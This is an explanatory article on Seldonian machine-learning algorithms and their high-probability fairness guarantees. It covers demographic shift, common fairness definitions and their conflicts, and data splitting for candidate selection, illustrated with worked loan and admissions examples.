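# Seldonian algorithms and fairness guarantees when demographics change

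## What a Seldonian algorithm promises and why changing demographics matter

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning algorithm that limits how often it returns a model that breaks a rule set by its user. The user writes the rule as a mathematical constraint, such as a cap on the difference between a model's errors for men and for women, and chooses the highest probability of failure they will accept. The algorithm returns either a model that has passed a statistical test of the constraint or no model. Researchers have used such algorithms to predict students' grades and to adjust insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes.

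The test relies on past records. A university that trains a model on the last ten years' applicants and applies it to next year's assumes that the two populations are similar. Whether the limit on unfairness still holds when the population changes depends on exactly what the algorithm guarantees, which is easy to misread.

### Why an objective is not enough

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, November 2019) starts from the standard design of learning algorithms. The designer picks a set Θ of possible models and an objective function f, such as accuracy, and the algorithm searches Θ for the model θ with the highest score. A user who wants to rule out some harm can try to remove the harmful models from Θ, but that requires knowing which ones they are, and nobody can tell from the weights of a neural network whether the robot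 it controls will injure someone. The usual alternative is to add a penalty for harm to f, but the user must then decide how heavily to weight it. If the weight is too small, the harm remains, and if it is too large, the model loses accuracy unnecessarily. Finding the right value takes data analysis that is hard even for specialists. With little data, a penalised model can also look harmless on the sample but discriminate when it is used on other people.

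This harm can be unintentional. Using the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, three standard methods predicted men's university grades too high and women's too low. In *AI Safety*, UMass Amherst's plain-language account of the work, the researchers argue that the people who apply such tools are often experts in medicine or business rather than statistics, so the algorithm's designers should be responsible for preventing misbehaviour.

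Their framework needs five terms. The data D are all the training records taken together, not a single record. The algorithm a is a function that takes a data set and outputs a model, so that a(D) is the model that results from training on D. A model is written θ. The constraint function g gives every model a number, and a number above zero means that the model is unacceptable. An admissions office might take the gap between men and women in average prediction error and subtract the largest gap it will tolerate, say 0.05 grade points; g is then positive exactly when the gap is too wide. Last comes δ, the largest acceptable probability of ending up with an unacceptable model. The requirement is:

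Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Thomas and colleagues place this requirement inside what they call a Seldonian optimisation problem:

maximise f(a) over all algorithms a in 𝒜,
subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i = 1, …, n

Here 𝒜 is the set of algorithms the designer will consider, and f now scores algorithms instead of models. There may be several constraints, each with its own δᵢ, and each holds separately. A user who needs two of them to hold together with a given probability must combine them into a single constraint. Finding the best algorithm in this sense is generally intractable, so an algorithm counts as Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints and is designed to do well on f, even if it is not the best.

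The user defines g but does not need to know its value for any particular model. The algorithm has to determine from the data which models satisfy the definition.

### Where the probability lies

The only random quantity in the requirement is D, which includes any random numbers the algorithm itself uses. The promise therefore concerns repeated runs of the algorithm, each on a new data set drawn from the same population. If a thousand universities each drew their own data set from the same population of applicants and ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.05, we should expect at most about fifty of them to receive an unfair model.

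The 95 per cent probability applies to the training procedure, not to the particular model a university receives. That model has a definite gap between men and women in the population, which either exceeds 0.05 or does not. This distinction is easier to miss when g itself contains a probability. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier whose user wants false negatives to occur at most 0.1 per cent of the time. The 0.1 per cent limits how often a fixed classifier produces false negatives, while δ limits how often training produces a classifier that exceeds that rate.

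The risk applies to each run separately, so someone who runs the algorithm k times on fresh data may face a probability of up to kδ that at least one run returns an unacceptable model.

Thomas and colleagues reached this formulation after rejecting two that look more natural. One searches for the best model θ subject to Pr(θ is safe) ≥ 1 − δ. A fixed model is either safe or unsafe, so that probability can only be 0 or 1. The condition therefore amounts to "choose a safe model", which doesn't help someone who does not know which models are safe.

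The other would constrain belief by allowing every model that the data support as safe with confidence 1 − δ and picking the best of those. One objection is that the set of allowed models would vary with the data, although the designer's goals presumably do not. The more serious objection is that the chance of error can grow with the number of models searched. Suppose the algorithm searches twenty models, all of them unfair, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking fair on a given data set. If those errors are independent, at least one model will look fair about 64 per cent of the time, and the algorithm will return an unfair model. In general, the failure probability can be as large as δ times the number of models in Θ, up to a maximum of 1, and practical searches cover far more than twenty models.

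The rejected form still appears in recent work. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) attributes its approach to the *Science* paper but writes the probability constraint on a policy P, with g a deterministic function of P, so nothing in the expression is random. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) keeps the original form, with a(D) inside the probability. Anyone checking a claimed guarantee can start by looking for a(D) there.

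A high-probability guarantee also differs from a guarantee about averages. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares Seldonian algorithms with conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that keep the expected loss below a chosen level. Individual runs can exceed that level even when the average stays below it. The Seldonian bound protects better against bad runs but is more conservative, and neither guarantee is stronger in every respect.

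### The procedure, and the option of returning nothing

The Seldonian algorithms for regression and classification in the *Science* paper share one skeleton:

1. Split the data D into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a single candidate model.
3. Use the other part, which played no role in that choice, to compute a high-confidence upper bound on g for the candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero; otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

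Testing a single candidate on untouched data is what stops the errors from piling up as they do in the belief-based formulation.

A Seldonian algorithm can return "No Solution Found" (NSF) because users can ask for guarantees it cannot provide. Some definitions of fairness contradict each other, so no model can satisfy both. Other requests are coherent but need more data than the user has, such as a very small δ with only a few hundred records. If users demanded certainty, the algorithm would be "paralyzed with indecision", as UMass Amherst puts it, because no finite data set can rule out all harm.

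Thomas and colleagues add NSF to the set of possible outputs and define g(NSF) to be at most zero, so NSF is always acceptable. This suits settings where an existing way of making decisions can stay in place. For example, a university can keep reading applications by hand, and a patient can keep the insulin settings a doctor chose. They concede that the framework may not be viable when the algorithm must produce a new decision. An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy every constraint but be useless, so the objective f has to give such an algorithm a low score.

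Because NSF counts as acceptable, the limit δ applies to all runs, including those that return no model, so it does not directly limit the share of returned models that are unfair. Suppose that 900 of the thousand universities get NSF, 100 get a model, and 50 of those models are unfair. The failure rate is 50 in 1,000, exactly the permitted 5 per cent, but half of the returned models are unfair. This is most likely to matter where data are scarce and the algorithm rarely returns a model.

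Two classes of algorithm differ in how they compute the upper bound. A strict Seldonian algorithm uses a bound such as Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of values within a known range. Such bounds are conservative and need a lot of data. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm uses a tighter, approximate bound, such as the one from Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. This assumption is rarely exactly true, but it is usually close when there are many records. In a synthetic hiring example in the *Science* supplement, the strict algorithm needed around 300,000 records to return a model more than half the time, while the quasi-Seldonian version needed around 10,000.

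The authors defend the approximate version by pointing out that medical research relies on the same tests. They ask designers to state their assumptions openly, and say that a t-test algorithm shouldn't be called Seldonian "for normally distributed data" when the real data will be only roughly normal. Some of the *Science* paper's grade-prediction and diabetes algorithms are quasi-Seldonian, so "with 95 per cent probability" sometimes means approximately 95 per cent.

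### From advertising to fairness

The method predates its name and comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a policy makes a series of decisions and receives rewards. A company that uses such a policy to choose web advertisements would like to know whether a new policy is worse before switching to it, because a worse policy loses clicks and customers. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on a new policy's expected return from data that other policies had collected. Later that year, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, they built a complete algorithm around such bounds. It searched for a candidate policy on one part of the data, tested it once on the rest, and returned either the policy or "No Solution Found". They called an algorithm "safe" if its guarantee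 was exact and "semi-safe" if it relied on a false but reasonable assumption. These terms later became "Seldonian" and "quasi-Seldonian".

That algorithm could enforce only one rule, that performance should not fall below a chosen level. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) let users define the constraint and extended the idea to regression. The *Science* version two years later added classification. The name honours Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, whose science dealt in probabilities. Asimov also invented the Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human. Thomas and colleagues read his fiction as showing that such laws fail because they leave no room for probability.

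UMass Amherst's *Seldonian ML* website lists later work on defences against corrupted training data and on machine-checked proofs of the safety and fairness guarantees. A machine-checked proof can show that a guarantee follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold, such as whether next year's applicants will resemble last year's.

### When the population changes

According to Stanford News (2019), the researchers wanted designers to be able to predict with confidence that a system trained on past data would be reliable in the real world. The 2019 mathematics justifies that confidence only if the system is used on the same population that the training data came from. In the grade-prediction example, g contains averages over people, which the supplement to the *Science* paper defines over the distribution that D came from. The fairness guarantee therefore applies only to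 that distribution. The authors listed the case where future data differ slightly as an open question.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that using the past to predict the future requires assuming that the future will somehow reflect the past, and that the guarantees are only approximate where this assumption fails. They added that in a changing environment, the error from treating a sample mean as normally distributed may be minor by comparison, which is useful to know when choosing between a strict and an approximate bound.

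Populations can change in countless ways, and no test can cover them all. Demographic shift is a narrow and tractable case. It involves a demographic attribute T, such as age group or home region, and two conditions:

- The proportions of the groups of T differ between training and deployment: Pr(T = t) changes for at least one group t.
- Within each group, everything else keeps its distribution: the joint distribution of features, outcomes and the fairness attribute S, given T = t, is the same before and after.

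In an invented example, a university predicts applicants' grades and wants the gap in average prediction error between men and women to stay within 0.05. Gender is the fairness attribute S. The demographic attribute T records whether an applicant comes straight from school or applies later in life, and women make up half of both groups. The model favours men by 0.02 among school leavers and by 0.12 among older applicants, perhaps because the training data included few of them. School leavers make up 90 per cent of the training population, so the overall gap is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.03, and the model is fair by the university's definition. The university then opens an evening programme, and half its applicants are now older. The gap becomes 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.07, which exceeds the 0.05 limit.

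No individual prediction has changed, and neither group has changed internally. Only the mix of applicants has changed, and the model exceeds the fairness limit once older applicants make up more than 30 per cent. A larger sample of the original population would not have helped, since it would only have given a more precise estimate of the 0.03. The original guarantee remains true, because the model is fair for the population that supplied the data.

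If only the ratio of men to women changes, this gap stays the same, because it compares the average for men with the average for women. The gap may widen when groups that the constraint does not mention, and that the model treats differently, grow or shrink.

The second condition makes a remedy possible. If the make-up within each group stays the same, old records can be reweighted by group to describe the new population. *Conformal Policy Control* credits Giguere and colleagues (2022) with extending the Seldonian framework on this basis. If the older applicants in the evening programme are also better prepared than their predecessors, the condition fails and reweighting by group is not enough.

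### What the framework leaves to its users

Thomas and colleagues say they do not try to give machines "a notion of morality or human-like values", and their framework does not prevent undesirable behaviour that its user never considered. For example, an admissions office that limits the gap between men and women does not thereby limit the gap between rich and poor applicants. Even for a single attribute, the office must define unfairness. Equal average errors and equal average predictions are both reasonable-sounding definitions of fairness, but no model can come close to satisfying both in the supplement's synthetic hiring example.

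The guarantee also covers only models that the algorithm returns. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate an existing model trained by a third party. Some of the hardest choices also come before any data is used. For the insulin example, Thomas and colleagues ask whether a slight rise in mildly low blood sugar would be acceptable in exchange for a significant fall in high blood sugar, and how to quantify "slight", "mildly" and "significant". They leave the answer to the medical practitioner who writes the constraint.

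## Writing a fairness requirement as a constraint

The simplest constraint limits a single average. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applications as fraudulent, and it wants the false-positive rate for women, the share of women's honest applications that the model flags, to be no higher than 20 per cent. Let H be 1 when the model flags an application and 0 when it does not, and let ξ (the Greek letter xi) stand for the condition that the applicant is a woman and the application is honest. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the share of ones, so E[H | ξ], the expected value of H among applications that meet the condition, is the false-positive rate for women. The constraint function is:

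g(θ) = E[H | ξ] − τ, with τ = 0.20

A model that flags 26 per cent of these applications has g = 0.06 and breaks the rule, while one that flags 15 per cent has g = −0.05 and satisfies it.

This rule covers only women, so a model that flagged 19 per cent of honest women and 1 per cent of honest men would pass. Most definitions of fairness therefore compare the averages of two groups.

### Five common definitions

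Write Ŷ for the model's prediction and Y for the true outcome, with 1 as the positive value of each, and S for the fairness attribute, here sex. The definitions below need three rates for each group s:

- the positive rate, PR(s) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = s);
- the false-positive rate, FPR(s) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Y = 0);
- the false-negative rate, FNR(s) = Pr(Ŷ = 0 | S = s, Y = 1).

Most of the definitions began as exact equalities, which a model trained on finite data will almost never meet. Thomas and colleagues therefore measured how far a model departs from equality and subtracted a tolerance ε. With f for women and m for men, the five they tested are:

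- Demographic parity: g(θ) = |PR(f) − PR(m)| − ε. Women and men get positive predictions at similar rates.
- Disparate impact: g(θ) = 0.8 − min(PR(f)/PR(m), PR(m)/PR(f)). The group with the lower positive rate gets at least 80 per cent of the other group's rate.
- Equal opportunity: g(θ) = |FNR(f) − FNR(m)| − ε. Among people whose true outcome is positive, the model misses similar shares of women and men.
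- Predictive equality: g(θ) = |FPR(f) − FPR(m)| − ε. Among people whose true outcome is negative, it wrongly gives similar shares a positive prediction.
- Equalized odds: both of the error rates are similar, for example g(θ) = |FPR(f) − FPR(m)| + |FNR(f) − FNR(m)| − ε.

The 80 per cent rule comes from American employment law. Under it, an employer that hires 50 per cent of its male applicants must hire at least 40 per cent of its female applicants. Thomas and colleagues trace the figure to a technical committee that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971.

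*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, and stated equal opportunity in terms of true-positive rates. A group's true-positive and false-negative rates add up to 1, so the gap between two groups is the same size whichever rate is used. In an example from *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022), a classifier recognises 38 of 44 passing students in one group and 32 of 36 in the other. The true-positive rates are 0.864 and 0.889, the false-negative rates are 0.136 and 0.111, and both gaps are about 0.025.

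For equalized odds, the exact formula can determine whether a classifier passes. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) requires both true-positive rates and false-positive rates to match across groups. Its example of a failure has two groups with true-positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and false-positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.4, this classifier passes if the limit applies to each gap (0.3 and 0.2) but fails if it applies to their sum (0.5).

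The names of fairness definitions also don't reliably identify their formulas. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Shifty algorithms, does not use the labels equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality in the common way given here. Anyone comparing its results with other work should compare the formulas rather than the names.

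Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen unintentionally when the lender has little training data on one of the groups. Second, demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. If 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women would repay, a model that approves exactly those people has a gap of 0.10 between its approval rates. Equalized odds always allows a perfect model, since such a model makes no errors in either group.

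### How an accurate model comes to be unfair

Thomas and colleagues built a synthetic hiring problem in which a model trained only for accuracy violates a rule about equal errors, even though the training data are balanced and the model has no access to anyone's sex.

A company predicts the aptitude of job applicants from one number, the quality of their résumé. Applicants belong to two equally large groups, A and B. Aptitude follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups, but its mean is 1 in A and −1 in B. The résumé score is the applicant's true aptitude plus random noise, also with standard deviation 1, and the noise does not favour either group. Unfairness here means predicting too high for one group and too low for the other, which the discrimination statistic measures:

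d(θ) = E[ŷ − Y | A] − E[ŷ − Y | B]

Here ŷ is the predicted aptitude. Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants and fitted a line to each set by least squares, which minimises the average squared error. The mean of d was −0.67, a large bias in favour of group B given that most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3.

More data would not help. With unlimited data the best straight line is ŷ = ⅔x, where x is the résumé score. The average applicant in A has a score of 1 and gets a prediction of ⅔, which is a third of a point too low. The average applicant in B has a score of −1 and gets −⅔, a third of a point too high. The difference between the two errors is again −0.67.

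The cause is the slope of ⅔. Résumé scores are partly luck, so across all applicants a very high score tends to overstate aptitude and a very low one to understate it. Least squares therefore pulls every prediction a third of the way towards the overall average of zero, which minimises the squared error for the pooled population. But group A scores higher than group B on average because its members are more able, so the same adjustment underrates group A and overrates group B on average.

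Fitting a separate line to each group would remove the average error, but the company would need to know each new applicant's group, which résumés often do not state, and have enough data on both groups. In another synthetic example, with only five training records per group, separate lines still produced an average d of 0.42. In the original problem, separate lines also predict a full point more for an applicant from A than for one from B with the same résumé, which some people would consider the real discrimination.

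With a single line through zero, d equals twice the slope minus 2. Reducing |d| to 0.1 therefore requires a slope of at least 0.95, which raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to about 0.91. Improving this kind of fairness makes the predictions less accurate here, so somebody has to decide how much unfairness is acceptable.

### Setting a tolerance instead of a penalty weight

With a penalty, the user expresses the fairness requirement through a weight λ, and the algorithm minimises the mean squared error plus λ|d|, where d is the discrimination statistic. In simulations of the hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues found that λ had to be about 4.9 to bring the average of d within 0.1 of zero. They found this value by trying many weights on 1,000 fresh training sets, which a real user would not have. Solving the objective as printed, with unlimited data, gives a threshold for λ of about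 0.85, and a user could not tell from the two values which to trust.

A weight λ that works well on one problem also does not carry over to another. On the Brazilian student data, ordinary regression gave a gap of −0.28 grade points between women and men. A weight of 0.1 narrowed the gap only to −0.26, while a weight of 1 narrowed it to −0.04. The right λ depends on how much accuracy the model loses as the gap shrinks.

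The Seldonian version replaces λ with a tolerance ε and sets g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε. The tolerance has the same units as the predicted quantity, so the meaning of a limit of 0.05 grade points is clear before anyone looks at the data. An admissions officer can judge whether that limit is acceptable, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge a λ of 4.9.

Thomas and colleagues note that when accuracy and fairness conflict, their regression algorithms, given plenty of data, tend to settle on models with a gap just under ε. Users should therefore set ε to a gap they would be content to see in practice, rather than the largest they would tolerate. Adding a penalty as well can reduce the gap further without weakening the guarantee. On the student data, the algorithm with ε = 0.05 produced a gap of 0.03, and a penalty with λ = 1 reduced it to 0.01.

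### Other choices in the formula

In an example from UMass Amherst, a user could express the same concern in two ways, by limiting the difference between men's and women's false-negative rates to 0.1 or by keeping the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller below 1.1. Rates of 2 and 4 per cent satisfy the first constraint, because they differ by only 0.02, but violate the second, because one is double the other. A difference suits a user who cares how many extra people are affected, since a gap of 0.08 in approval rates means 800 fewer approvals per 10,000 applicants. A ratio suits a rare and serious outcome, where a small absolute gap can still mean that one group bears twice the risk.

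Ratios also depend on which outcome counts as positive. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D* trains a model on 1,000 German credit records and requires a disparate-impact ratio of at least 0.9, stricter than the legal 0.8, with δ = 0.05. It codes a high credit risk as 1, so the ratio compares the rates at which men and women are marked as bad risks. Suppose a lender approves 95 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women. The ratio of approval rates is 0.84, which satisfies the 80 per cent rule, but the ratio of refusal rates is 5 to 20, or 0.25, which does not. Demographic parity is unaffected because it uses the difference between the two rates, which is 0.15 either way. Reversing the coding also turns false positives into false negatives, so it swaps equal opportunity and predictive equality.

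The failure probability δ should reflect how much harm an unfair model would do before someone noticed, and how often the algorithm will run. A lender that retrains every month with δ = 0.05 faces a risk of up to 60 per cent that at least one model in the year is unfair. A smaller δ requires more data and makes the algorithm more likely to return No Solution Found.

With several constraints, the risks add up. If two constraints each have a δ of 0.05, the probability that both hold is at least 90 per cent. To raise this to 95 per cent, the user can give each a δ of 0.025, or write a single constraint g(θ) = max(g₁(θ), g₂(θ)), which is at most zero exactly when both parts are. The choice also depends on how the algorithm computes a bound on a formula with several terms, because it has to estimate every extra term from the same data.

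### Requirements that cannot hold together

Some combinations of fairness requirements are impossible to satisfy, however much data there is. In the hiring problem, equal average predictions conflict with equal average errors because, for any model, the gap in predictions and the gap in errors differ by exactly the gap in true average aptitude. That gap is 2 points, so the gap in predictions, the gap in errors, or both must be at least 1 point.

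Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict in a similar way. If a fraction p of a group has the positive outcome, the group's positive rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When two groups have the same error rates, their positive rates differ by (p₁ − p₂)(TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the groups have the same base rate p or the model approves people regardless of their true outcome. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would repay a loan, and the model approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. The gap in approval rates is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is within a tolerance of 0.15. Meeting a tolerance of 0.08 with equal error rates would require reducing TPR − FPR from 0.7 to 0.4, which would make the model much worse at distinguishing borrowers who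 would repay from those who would not.

The best-known result of this kind concerns risk scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30 per cent have the positive outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the positive outcome get the same average score in both groups.
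- Balance for the negative class: people with the negative outcome do too.

They proved that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let x be the average score within a group of people with the positive outcome, and y the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). Balance gives both groups the same x and y, so they must have the same p unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

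Allowing tolerances does not remove the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their result explains much of the argument over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics correctly found that its errors fell more heavily on black defendants, a failure of balance, while defenders correctly found that it was calibrated for both black and white defendants.

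No Solution Found can mean that the constraints are incompatible or that there is too little data. Comparing the groups' base rates before writing the constraints can therefore prevent a long, needless search for more records.

### A precise guarantee on the wrong measure

A guarantee stated to the second decimal place may give people more confidence in a model than the underlying fairness measure justifies. The strongest reason for this worry is a proof by Hardt and colleagues, which applies to their own definitions too. All five definitions above use only the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group, and the proof shows that no test of this kind can distinguish certain situations that have different causes and that people might judge differently. If two such situations produce the same statistics, a Seldonian algorithm will treat them alike, whatever the value of δ.

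The recorded outcome can be wrong as well. COMPAS, for example, predicts arrests. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model with equal error rates on arrests will not have equal error rates on conduct.

The developers leave the definition of fairness to the user. UMass Amherst presents this as the main purpose of a flexible interface, and Thomas and colleagues argue that people may not use fair algorithms at all if the guarantee on offer is not the one they want. Seldonian ML warns that the definitions in its loan tutorial may not be the right ones in practice. Doctors and lenders, with the people affected by their decisions, are better placed than algorithm designers to say whether missed approvals matter more than bad loans. But the case for Seldonian algorithms starts from the observation that such users are often not experts in statistics, and several of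 the choices above are statistical. A lender that applies the 80 per cent rule to refusals instead of approvals may get the opposite verdict on the same model, even though its view of fairness has not changed. Leaving the choice to users is therefore reasonable only if someone shows them what each formula would allow.

### The loan example

A single invented example will run through the rest of the procedure. A lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and approval is the positive prediction. The fairness attribute S is sex. The demographic attribute T is whether the applicant lives in a city or a rural area, because the lender plans to expand outside the cities and expects that mix to change. In the training population, 80 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the men live in a city. The model's approval rates are:

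| | City | Rural | Overall, with 80% in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.460 |
| Men | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.488 |

The lender chooses demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.08. The gap is 0.488 − 0.460 = 0.028, so g(θ) = 0.028 − 0.08 = −0.052 and the model is fair by this definition. It would also meet the 80 per cent rule, with a ratio of 0.94.

The lender chooses S based on whom the model might treat unfairly, and T based on which proportions are likely to change. Its past records must include both, although the model need not use either to make a prediction. (The supplement to the *Science* paper uses the letter T for what is S here.) If the lender were also worried about unfair treatment of rural applicants, it would need a second constraint with residence as the fairness attribute.

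As with the university's older applicants, the overall gap hides a larger one. In rural areas, the model's approval rate is 14 percentage points lower for women than for men. The overall gap will widen as the rural share grows. The lender does not know any of the rates in the table. It has a file of past applications, which it must use both to find a model and to judge whether that model's g is below zero.

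## Splitting the data and choosing a candidate model

The lender can use past applications to check how a model treats women and men, but this check is unreliable if the lender chose the model because it looked fair on those same applications.

Suppose the file holds 1,250 women and 1,250 men, and the tolerance is a gap of 8 percentage points. The search covers 1,000 models, all unfair because each approves men 10 points more often than women. For simplicity, suppose also that only gaps in men's favour count and that the measured gap is normally distributed. With approval rates near one half, the measured gap has a standard error of about 2 points, which is roughly how far it tends to fall from the true gap. A 95 per cent upper bound adds 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 points, to the measured gap, so a model passes if its measured gap is at most 4.7 points.

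Any one of these models has only a 0.4 per cent chance of having a measured gap that low. If their errors are independent, though, about four of the thousand will on average, and the chance that at least one will is 98 per cent. A lender that keeps the model with the smallest measured gap can expect that gap to be about 0.035. It adds the margin, gets 0.068 and concludes that the model is fair. On a fresh sample of the same size, the same model would again have only a 0.4 per cent chance of passing.

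The bound allows for chance error in the result of one model, but the lender applied it to the luckiest result from a thousand, so the chances of error added up as they did in the earlier example of twenty models. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, which documents UMass Amherst's software for building these algorithms, compares the mistake to a drug trial in which researchers check for an effect on headaches, then fevers, then car accidents, until some difference turns up by chance. Models in a real search resemble one another, so a thousand of them give fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky result.

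### Why the split preserves the guarantee

Write D₁ for the part of the data that chooses the candidate and D₂ for the part that tests it. Let θc be the candidate, and let U(θ, D₂) be the upper bound on g(θ) that the test computes from D₂. The proof needs two assumptions. D₁ and D₂ are independent, and for any model θ fixed in advance, the bound falls below the true value with probability at most δ:

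Pr(g(θ) > U(θ, D₂)) ≤ δ

The argument then takes three steps:

1. A failure means that the algorithm returns an unfair model. No Solution Found counts as fair, so the returned model must be θc, and it must have passed the test. That gives U(θc, D₂) ≤ 0 < g(θc), so in every failure the bound lies below the true value.
2. Fix D₁ at any particular data set d₁. The candidate is now one fixed model θ, and because D₂ is independent of D₁, fixing D₁ does not change the distribution of D₂. Hence Pr(failure | D₁ = d₁) ≤ Pr(g(θ) > U(θ, D₂)) ≤ δ.
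3. This holds for every d₁, so it also holds on average: Pr(failure) = E[Pr(failure | D₁)] ≤ δ.

The second step is not valid if D₂ was used to help choose the candidate, because D₂ is then probably a data set on which that model looks fair.

The proof also gives a slightly stronger bound on the probability of failure, δ times the probability that the candidate is unfair, because the algorithm cannot fail if the candidate is fair. With δ = 0.05 and a search that produces an unfair candidate one time in five, the bound is 1 per cent. For a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, the second assumption holds only approximately, so the conclusion is also approximate.

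### What the search minimises

The guarantee holds however bad the candidate is, but a bad candidate usually fails the test and leaves the user with nothing. Thomas and colleagues therefore built their search around a prediction of the test's result. For every model it considers, the search does the following:

1. It computes the primary loss on D₁, such as the mean squared error or the share of wrong decisions.
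2. It measures g on D₁, along with how much the individual values vary.
3. It predicts the upper bound by adding the margin that the test would add with |D₂| records, multiplied by two.
4. If the predicted bound is at most zero, the model's score is its loss. Otherwise the score is a penalty larger than any possible loss, plus the predicted bound.

In symbols, with Û for the predicted bound and L_max for the penalty:

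Û(θ) = (g measured on D₁) + 2 × (margin for |D₂| records)

score(θ) = loss(θ) if Û(θ) ≤ 0, and L_max + Û(θ) otherwise

The candidate is the model with the lowest score. The search uses the number of records in D₂ but not their contents, which is harmless because the user fixed that number beforehand.

The table applies this rule to three invented loan models, with L_max = 1 and equal numbers of women and men in the test part. Model B has the same overall gap as the lender's model in the running example.

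| Model | Error on D₁ | Gap on D₁ | Score with 2,500 test records | Score with 10,000 test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.060 | 1.046 | 1.013 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.028 | 1.014 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.010 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With 2,500 test records, the doubled margin is 0.066. Only C stays under the tolerance of 0.08 when this margin is added to its measured gap, so the search picks C, the least accurate of the three. With 10,000 records, the doubled margin falls to 0.033, so B also qualifies and the search picks it. Model A's measured gap is within the tolerance, but adding the doubled margin puts it over in both cases.

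The doubling is a rule of thumb, but some widening is necessary. With the smaller test part, a model passes if its measured gap on D₂ is at most 0.047. Without the doubling, the search would accept any model with a gap of up to 0.047 on D₁, and a model with a true gap of 0.047 would fail the test half the time. With the doubling, the search accepts gaps of up to 0.014, and a model with a true gap of 0.014 passes about 95 per cent of the time. The search also tends to choose models whose gaps on D₁ are small partly by chance, as in the example of the thousand models, so their gaps on D₂ will usually be somewhat larger.

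The drawback is that the search rejects some good models. If B's true gap is 0.028, it would pass the smaller test about 83 per cent of the time, but the search still penalises it. A user who prefers B despite the risk of getting No Solution Found could use a smaller multiplier without affecting the guarantee.

The working code in UMass' tutorial *Candidate Selection* maximises a score, and a model predicted to fail the safety test scores −100,000 minus its predicted bound. The constant only has to be lower than the score of any acceptable model. Subtracting the bound gives slightly unfair models higher scores than very unfair ones, so a search that starts among unfair models can move towards fairer ones. Unlike the fairness weight λ, the penalty does not need careful tuning, because it never trades a little unfairness for a little accuracy.

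Shifty's test concerns the deployment population, so its search has to predict the bound for that population. Suppose the lender knows only that the future rural share will be between 20 and 60 per cent, and a model decides wrongly on 10 per cent of city applications and 20 per cent of rural ones. Its overall error then lies between 12 and 16 per cent. The candidate loss that Giguere and colleagues print takes the infimum ("inf") over the possible proportions, which is 12 per cent here, but the worst-case error is the supremum, 16 per cent. Code that followed the printed formula would favour models that do well under the most favourable mix of applicants. This could reduce accuracy, but it could not raise the failure probability above δ, because the test does not use the loss.

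### Using other training methods

The proof places no condition on how D₁ is used to produce the candidate, so the lender can use any training method. It can fit a neural network, adjust the approval threshold by hand, or ask a consultant for a model, as long as nobody involved has used D₂. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, describes software that accepts any parametric model, meaning one with a fixed set of adjustable numbers, including models written in scikit-learn and PyTorch. The toolkit's search method does not support random forests, but the same test could be applied to a random forest trained on D₁ alone.

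A method that ignores fairness will often produce a candidate that fails the fairness test. The least-squares line from the synthetic hiring problem has a gap of 0.67, so it has almost no chance of meeting a tolerance of 0.1 on a reasonably large test set. Ignoring fairness makes sense only when the most accurate model also happens to be fair.

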